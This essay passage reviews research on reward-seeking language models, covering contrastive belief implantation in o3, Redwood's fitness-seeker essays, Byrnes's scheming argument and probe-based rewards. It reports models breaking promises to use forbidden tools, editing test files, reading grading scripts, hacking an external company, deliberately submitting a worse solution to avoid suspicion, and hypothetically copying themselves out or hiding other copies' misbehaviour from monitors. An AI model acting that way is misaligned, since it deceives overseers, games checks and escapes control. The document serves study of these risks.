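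The easiest way to change a model's belief about what the grader rewards would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. This sometimes exposes a reward-seeker. A late training version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. But capable models often suspect a test, and a reward-seeker that does can pass for an obedient model. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because the real graders would reward that.

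The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model. They generated thousands of memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents from a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic graders reward a certain style of code. They then trained the model to predict this text, just as it had earlier been trained on ordinary text. The documents described only what the graders rewarded. They never showed an AI acting on that information, because the model might have imitated the behaviour.

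Teaching a model a single belief turned out to be an ambiguous test of what it pursues. If a model learns that graders like a certain style and starts to use it, it may be trying to please the graders, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. In one early trial, researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style to please them.

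To rule this out, each set of documents gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences. The researchers trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader prefers feature f and the rival prefers its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, defines the grader gap as

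gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the rival doesn't − rate of f when the rival prefers f and the grader doesn't

If the copies use f in 90% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the rival has a negative gap.

Percentage points can mislead when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. For comparisons across many tasks, the researchers therefore measured the same difference in log-odds instead of percentage points, converting each rate R to log(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

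### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of o3, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities. They began with coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. The four authorities were the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. The researchers trained a separate copy of each snapshot for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, which made 36 copies per snapshot.

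The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later snapshots were merely better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python exercises but small or uncertain on a set of longer, more realistic programming tasks.

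Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In their main test, a model must complete a programming task with a file-editing tool. Using the tool requires administrator rights, and to get them the model must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

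| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing about doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by nearly 70. The late snapshot's reasoning sometimes made the choice explicit. In one example that the researchers selected, the reasoning mentioned that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. But it also mentioned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped, and it ended with a decision to promise and use the tool anyway.

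The 87% is close to how often the late snapshot broke its promise before it had read any of the documents, so the documents hardly made it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, and that result bears on the dispute between Turner and his critics. A model whose main goal was to solve the task would have used the tool whichever belief it held about the grader. But when the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it needed the tool to finish and the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done.

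In that condition, the model gave up the task for what it thought was the grader's approval. This is close to the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimiser, but it doesn't meet his full test. The model made no attempt to influence its reward, and the evidence comes from few kinds of task, although a second task, which puts a model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern. The model may also have been somewhat drawn to honesty for its own sake. The early snapshot kept its promise 76% of the time under the same belief, and the researchers suspect that the documents made promises more prominent in general. But the drop to 9% is hard to explain unless the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

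### Checking the method on known cases

Nobody knows o3's true motives, so the researchers tried the method on models whose motives they had some reason to know. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured. On one style choice, for instance, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users was the only exception, slightly favouring the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

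Models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for any program that passed its tests, and they had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

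The documents never mentioned test files, so learning only to edit those files would not explain the model's greater sensitivity to which loops or quotation marks a grader likes. That sensitivity suggests that the model had learned something more general about satisfying graders.

Training models on overt reward hacking can also make them behave worse on prompts unlike those in training, according to Højmark and colleagues' summary of work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers use the training prompt to request the behaviour that the reward encourages. The model is then less likely to learn that reward and instructions conflict, though it may still generalise badly.

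### How far the o3 results extend

The o3 snapshots had received no safety training, so their numbers don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Safety training might reduce the gap but won't necessarily remove it. The original gpt-oss-120b, a released model with safety training, still leaned towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues also worry that safety training could teach a reward-seeking model what safety graders reward without changing its goals.

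The evidence of growth comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on false documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked for. The researchers needed many attempts to get the documents right, so if the method found no gap in a new model, that might be because the documents were unconvincing rather than because the model had good motives. More capable models may also learn to recognise implanted beliefs.

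The method measures how much a belief about the grader affects behaviour, but not why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining and so keep a different goal. Either model would show the same gap as long as it thought a grader was watching. The researchers also count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader, so their "reward-seeking" covers more than the wish for a training reward that Turner discusses.

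### Signs of graders inside other models

Models from other training runs also pay attention to their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, an automatic monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes. These signs can appear even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentions grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished training tasks it could exploit from those it couldn't. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

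A model can be aware of a grader without working for its approval. Anthropic describes most of the awareness it found in Fable 5 as a passive belief that someone would grade the work. Suppressing this awareness mainly removed habits of style and presentation that graders liked, and no serious misbehaviour emerged. The representations of this awareness were also less active in deployment than in training.

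Some behaviour suggests more clearly that systems are targeting the grader. Snapshots of o3 searched for and read the grading script in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. In another case, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

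One incident from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos doesn't fit a simple desire for reward. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about its score would have had no obvious reason to do this unless it expected to lose the score if someone became suspicious. It might also have wanted to avoid getting caught, which is a different motive from wanting a high score.

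### Goals that fit training equally well

Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such alternatives deserve as much attention as reward-seeking. In its account, a motive produces actions, the actions earn reward, the reward strengthens the motive, and the developer eventually deploys a model that still has the motive. A motive is "fit" to the extent that it survives this process. A model that aims at any late step in the process will do well in training, and reward is only one of those steps.

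The essay calls models with such aims fitness-seekers. One kind wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return that follows its current action. When a model gets a single reward at the end of a task, as language models usually do, every action in the task has the same return, so the two kinds behave identically. They could differ if a developer rewarded individual steps, because the second kind would then have no reason to help another step unless doing so raised the return for its current action. A third kind wants to be the model that does the work after deployment, even if that requires giving up reward.

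Two other kinds of model can fit training just as well. A schemer pursues deployment only as a step towards a long-term goal, such as gaining power. A kludge has a mix of habits and smaller motives that together score well, rather than a single goal. All of these models would behave in nearly the same way in training, so Redwood Research argues that the reward can't determine which one emerges. That depends on which kinds of motive a network learns most easily.

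Fitness-seekers may have an advantage here because a single goal that applies to every task gets strengthened on every task, unlike a habit that is useful only for spreadsheets. Schemers also have a single goal, but they have to keep in mind why they are behaving well and be ready to stop. If training never calls on that reasoning, it may fade, leaving a model that behaves well in training for its own sake. The argument is plausible but untested, and the essay doesn't claim that fitness-seekers are certain to arise. On Turner's reasoning, a kludge would be more likely, since trained motives build up from many separate reinforcements.

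One proposed way to tell these models apart is to give a model full control of its own reward in a sealed environment and tell it the truth about the test. For example, the developer could offer the cleaning robot maximum reward for leaving the office dirty and tell it that it will never be deployed if it accepts.

| What the robot wants | An ordinary shift | The honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floors | Cleans | Cleans |
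| Reward for this shift | Cleans | Takes the reward |
| To be the robot in use | Cleans | Cleans |
| Deployment, to gain power later | Cleans | Cleans |

The test detects only the robot that wants reward now. Even that robot might refuse if it suspects that the developer will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Developers would probably also have other evidence, such as clumsy attempts to seize the reward, because a model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing by waiting for a better opportunity.

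How developers respond to this evidence may matter more than whether they find it. If they keep training until the model passes the honest test, the result could equally be a model that pursues clean floors, one that no longer believes such tests, or one that aims above all to stay in use. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to make this problem worse. A company whose model is visibly misaligned can deploy it anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors.

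The differences also affect how safely a developer can use one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that pursues only its own reward has no reason to hide another copy's misbehavior, and will report it if reporting is rewarded. A monitor that aims to keep the model in use might not report the misbehavior, since a report could lead the developer to withdraw every copy. Episode length matters too, as it did for the robot with ten steps, and a model might treat its whole deployment as a single episode.

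A later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that misbehaviour in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though still incoherently. It considers such models less dangerous than schemers in some ways. Their goals often take few resources to satisfy, and one copy usually doesn't pursue another's reward. A developer could also redirect a fitness-seeker quickly by improving the reward, or perhaps just by describing the new reward accurately, because the model would mainly need to update its beliefs about which behaviour is rewarded.

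The same flexibility makes its work hard to trust. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check. A cleaning robot of this kind would clean the lobby but not the cupboards that nobody opens. This approach may be enough for a program with thorough tests, but a safety analysis can look careful and still be wrong in ways that take years to discover. Redwood Research compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it.

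A model's motives may also change during use. A model that seeks a high score must interpret that goal when nobody is scoring it. It might act as if it were still in training, in case it is, or act on its other motives. If those are mostly good, a model that only partly seeks reward could behave better when it believes no one is grading it. If they include even a slight desire for power, it could behave much worse. One copy might also pass that desire on to others through shared notes or memory.

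A model could also be hard to classify as wanting either the outcome or the reward. Redwood Research describes one that sincerely wants to help but has learned from training that people want whatever gets rewarded. When a user asks for working software, it edits the tests because it believes that is what the user is really asking for. In most situations it would look like a reward-seeker. But because it is mistaken about what the user wants, convincing it that the user wants the software to work might be enough to make it stop.

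## What is gained by letting the reward read the system's internal states?

A cleaning robot that skips the cupboards nobody opens can report "all clean" and earn the same reward as one that cleans them. The difference is inside the robots, because one of them represents the cupboards as dirty while it writes its report. If a designer could detect this, the reward could depend on it:

R = R_outcome − λ·p

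Here p is the probability that the robot believes its report is false, estimated from the activity of its network, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 20 and p is 0.9, the robot loses 18 points for the lie, whether or not anyone opens a cupboard.

Like a satisfaction signal, this reward depends on the system's internal state, but it uses what the system believes or intends rather than how satisfied it is. The second term doesn't penalize a robot that did a bad job and admits it, or reward a robot for being delighted with its work.

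### Honesty and not getting caught

The case for such rewards comes mainly from Steven Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's plan for grounded rewards. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world. This covers rewards on outcome features, including most learned reward models, since a reward model for a language model scores only the text. His argument can be set out in five premises:

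1. A behaviourist reward penalises only the rule-breaking that the grader detects.
2. No grader detects all of it.
3. So training consistently reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them", but reinforces "follow the rules" only some of the time.
4. Over time, a system's motivation shifts towards whatever training reinforces more consistently.
5. A system that has come to like undetected rule-breaking in small matters will also like it in large ones.

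Byrnes concludes that these rewards will eventually produce scheming, meaning that the AI will pretend to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. His main example is an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it could. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal. If the original wanted to write a great scientific paper, the copy could hire ghostwriters. Byrnes is mostly concerned with future AI that learns the way the brain does, but he thinks the argument applies equally to language models if they come to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning rather than from their initial training on text.

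The first premise is close to a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third depends on how well the system can predict what the grader will catch. Suppose a robot loses 2 points if it reports a broken vase, 20 if it hides one and the inspector finds it, and none if the inspector doesn't. If the inspector checks a random fifth of the rooms, the robot loses 4 points on average by hiding a vase, so reporting it is better. But if the robot can tell which rooms the inspector will check, it scores best by reporting the broken vases in those rooms and hiding the rest. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points won't change this, because the robot only hides vases where the inspector won't look.

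Byrnes examined the fourth premise in *Self-dialogue* (2025), an earlier essay in which he argues both sides. The optimist points out that an action can become attractive even if it is only sometimes rewarded, which is why people keep checking their phones for "likes". Honesty could become attractive in the same way, even if a few lies are rewarded too. The pessimist replies that a system rewarded for saying what it believes will sooner or later say something it only 95% believes, get the same reward, and then try 90%. Training will gradually provide plenty of evidence that the reward depends on what the system says, not on whether it believes it. People can avoid a nicotine addiction by never smoking, but it is much harder for a system to avoid ever having a slightly less honest thought.

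In the o3 experiments, a model's honesty came to depend on what it thought the grader wanted, which supports this premise for one training run. The fifth premise has less support. Byrnes compares the system to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and then sincerely wants to go into space. An adult can easily keep the child off a rocket but would find it hard to prevent the wish. The comparison shows how a small habit could grow into a large ambition, but not how often this would happen.

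A commenter on the 2025 essay objects that training can reinforce sneaky behaviour only if the behaviour brings a benefit within the period the reward covers, which is currently short. Byrnes answers that people readily plan beyond anything they have been rewarded for, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. This is a fair reply for an AI that plans as people do, but the commenter's conclusion that scheming "might happen" still fits the evidence better than Byrnes's claim that such rewards are doomed.

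### The optimistic replies

Byrnes considers the reply to his argument that developers can catch and punish sneaky behaviour, if necessary by setting honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. He compares this to punishing a prisoner who has tried to escape several times. If a riot later leaves the front door open and the guards dead, the prisoner won't wait for the police, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him wanting to leave. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check on a system's motives, but not as the main way to give it good ones.

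The comparison with the prisoner is partly circular. He wanted to be free before anyone punished him, but a newly trained system may not yet want to break rules. Frequent honeypots early in training might keep it from developing that desire, provided it rarely succeeds in breaking rules elsewhere.

Another reply is that training should favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" because the first motive is simpler. Byrnes points out that reinforcement learning systems already learn exceptions that help predict reward. For example, a system that plays Pac-Man can learn that touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

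Developers could also give the reward model more labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes replies that a system that can fool a person can also fool a model trained on that person's labels, and that such models often give strange scores to unfamiliar inputs. A penalty for anything unfamiliar might prevent this, but it would also discourage new ideas.

A more promising suggestion is to make the grader more capable as the system improves, for example by giving it AI assistants. Byrnes first dismissed this because the assistants would make mistakes. The commenter replied that they don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes accepted part of this and revised the essay, though he still thinks a system would learn to want whatever the assistants miss. The broken vases example suggests that the commenter is right as long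 as the system can't predict what the assistants will miss. Even an inspector who misses four rooms in five can make honesty more rewarding than dishonesty if the robot doesn't know which rooms the inspector will miss.

Byrnes also discusses MONA, a method that rewards each step according to an overseer's opinion of it and ignores its later results. MONA removes much of a system's reason to plot over the long term, but he expects it to make systems less capable. He similarly objects to keeping a system too ignorant to scheme, because such a system would probably also be too weak to help defend the world against more dangerous AI.

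The remaining two replies appeal to experience. One is that models trained on human feedback don't try to copy themselves and launch coups, and the other is that companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models cheating. Byrnes answers the first by saying that human feedback has so far made only limited changes to abilities that models acquired from text. He is less confident about models trained on tasks with checkable answers, which have often lied and cheated. He expects companies to remove the lies they notice, which would leave the well-hidden ones.

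### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes bases his alternative on people. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that some human drives respond to what a person thinks as well as to what happens. For example, someone who sees a large spider and closes their eyes stays frightened as long as they believe it is nearby. If the brain produced an unpleasant signal only when a spider was in view, people would soon learn to close their eyes to feel better.

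He suggests that the brain learns to predict the signal, and that the predictor also responds to related thoughts. Its output then becomes part of the reward. He thinks sympathy works the same way. A built-in detector for faces, voices and other signs of people trains a predictor. This predictor still responds when nobody else is there, but it learns only when somebody is. If it also learned when people were alone, they would gradually learn that harming an absent friend has no unpleasant consequences.

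Byrnes illustrates the result by imagining a supernatural being who offers to buy Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea if Byrnes presses a button that vaporises a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, so a system deterred only by the risk of getting caught would have no reason to refuse. Byrnes refuses because the thought of killing the aliens is immediately unpleasant.

Byrnes's other main example is approval. People enjoy impressing their friends, and they get a faint version of the same reward from imagining that their friends can see them. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud wearing a pair alone. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people got this faint reward 10,000 times a day. If he is right, a person can find honesty rewarding even when no one is watching, an effect that a behaviourist reward can't produce.

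This is Byrnes's hypothesis about the brain, and human behaviour supports it only in part. Many people resist temptation in private, but plenty cheat when they expect to get away with it, and psychopaths seem to feel little sympathy. Byrnes notes that the desire for approval can also make someone want to impress a friend tomorrow, which may lead to deception. He doesn't think every reward on internal states is an improvement either, and believes that curiosity, for example, makes AI systems harder to align. He hasn't worked out exactly which rewards on thoughts would avoid his argument, and says more theoretical work is needed before anyone could build one.

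### An internal measure of success

A designer who wants to reward an internal state first has to find it in the network. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found in *How's it going?* that language models internally represent how well things are going for them relative to their goals, and that training on a simple outcome reward uses this representation.

The researchers trained models to move through a text maze with three types of tile, each marked by an emoji of a different office supply. Gold tiles added 20 points, Mold tiles subtracted 10, and neutral Path tiles subtracted 0.1. The models never saw these names, and the researchers chose emoji with as little emotional meaning as possible, so that any link to good or bad would have to come from the training. Each attempt lasted 15 steps. Every visited tile turned into Mold, so a model couldn't collect points by going back and forth between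 two tiles.

After training, the researchers wrote 5,000 routes for each type of tile. Each route ended on that type and used only Path tiles before it. They ran the model on these routes and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the letter that gave the direction of the last move. The vector for Gold is a difference of averages:

v_Gold = (mean activation before Gold) − (mean activation before Mold or Path)

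The vector for Mold swaps the roles of the two tiles. Before training, the two vectors were weakly opposed, with cosines between −0.13 and −0.23 at the layer where they differed most. After training, they were strongly opposed, with cosines between −0.84 and −0.95. The model placed Gold and Mold near opposite ends of a single axis, though it could have learned them as two unrelated categories.

Han and colleagues then added multiples of each vector to a model's activations while it wrote about other things, a technique known as steering. Adding the Mold vector had four effects:

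- The model described its feelings, and the emoji, more negatively.
- It began to doubt correct answers to school mathematics problems.
- It became less confident in its answers to factual questions, whether or not they were right.
- It refused more requests, including harmless ones.

The Gold vector had the opposite effects. Subtracting either vector had much the same effect as adding the other. In one case, a model correctly calculated that some dogs needed 147 kilograms of food a week, then repeatedly withdrew the answer, redid the calculation and got 147 again.

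The vectors had these effects even on models that had never been exposed to the maze. Han and colleagues therefore argue that training used an existing axis instead of creating one. Vectors of the same strength taken from a model before maze training did almost nothing.

They call what the axis measures functional welfare, meaning how well a system is meeting its goals, judging by its behaviour. They don't claim that the models experience anything, and they allow that a model may only act as if it had goals. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* uses the term similarly and cites a finding that Google's Gemma 3 acts more and more frustrated when users keep rejecting its answers.

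The axis also seems to follow success on other tasks. When the researchers truthfully told a model that its answer was right or wrong, its activations moved in the expected direction. The words "right" and "wrong" could explain some of that movement. But correct and incorrect answers also differed along the axis when the model was about equally confident in them, so the axis measures more than confidence. It also measures more than positive language. Vectors for positive and negative sentiment affected three of the four behaviours but didn't cause the endless doubting, and the Gold vector still influenced the doubting after the researchers removed the part of the vector related to sentiment.

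The effects largely survived when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, used a larger model or one from OpenAI, changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, or updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. The effects were weaker in models without instruction tuning. But all the training used one kind of maze, and only one of the models was from outside the Qwen family. Language models judged most of the responses, and the researchers didn't check those judgements against people's.

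Supervised training, in which a model imitated 50,000 routes that collected Gold and avoided Mold but received no reward, largely reproduced the effect. The exception was a model in which this training updated all the parameters. Its two vectors no longer had mirror-image effects on doubting and refusal. Han and colleagues suspect that supervised training engages the axis more weakly, but the result suggests that a model doesn't need a reward signal to connect an arbitrary symbol with success.

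An outcome-based reward can therefore engage an internal measure of success, even if the designer never mentions one. This doesn't show that the model pursues the measure. Someone can feel proud of repairing a roof without having done it to feel proud. To test whether the model pursues the measure or the Gold, an experiment would have to let the model raise the measure without reaching any Gold.

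The steering results are also a reason not to use this measure as the reward. A model steered towards success became more confident in its wrong answers and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Rewarding a high reading would be similar to rewarding a high self-grade, because both can rise without the work getting better.

### Rewarding what a model represents as true

A more useful internal reading would give the designer information about the work itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as facts. They used probes, small models trained to predict some property of a text from a larger model's activations. Checking facts with a strong model and web search is expensive, but a probe can learn to imitate the checker's verdicts from a limited number of examples.

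The researchers began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the factual claims and checked them online. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate the probability that each was false.

When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt in which it can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. Two more probes estimate the probability that a retraction or a correction has dealt with the problem. The reward is

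R = (probe's score) × (legibility) × (relevance)

The original Gemma model scores the last two factors. Because the reward multiplies all three, a response that does well on the probe but is unreadable or off topic still gets a low reward.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model on its own made only 10 fewer. Inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it prevented another 35, apparently because seeing them made the model more careful. The retractions and corrections themselves resolved a net 13. The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. The probes caught 56% of the false claims that remained, and the model corrected 22% of the caught claims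 and properly retracted 36%.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800.

Another test compared the probes with the model's own grades. The original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and either the probes or Gemma's own scores from 1 to 10 helped to select the best. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The model's activations evidently contained information about its errors that its grades did not reflect. This is the clearest evidence that a designer can gain something by reading internal states directly.

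The main objection to such rewards is that training against an internal reading can change the reading without changing the behaviour. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the trained model's response. They also checked for several ways in which the model could have cheated:

- It could have made fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, so some of the 58% may come from saying less.
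- Its answers could have got worse in other ways. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.
- It could have lost other abilities. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points.
- Its activations could have changed so that the probes no longer worked on them. The probes selected equally good responses from either model's activations.

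These checks are encouraging, but Gemini provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the results could reflect its mistakes. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that a model might still learn to evade the probes with longer training.

The frozen copy also limits what the experiment can show about Byrnes's proposal. During training, the reward depends on the model's text and how the frozen copy represents it, not on the model's own activations. By Byrnes's definition, this is still a behaviourist reward, and it resembles an ordinary reward model with a small trainable part. If two models write the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other as a deliberate lie, they get the same score. To tell them apart, the designer would have to read the activations of the model in training, but then training could directly alter the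 reading.
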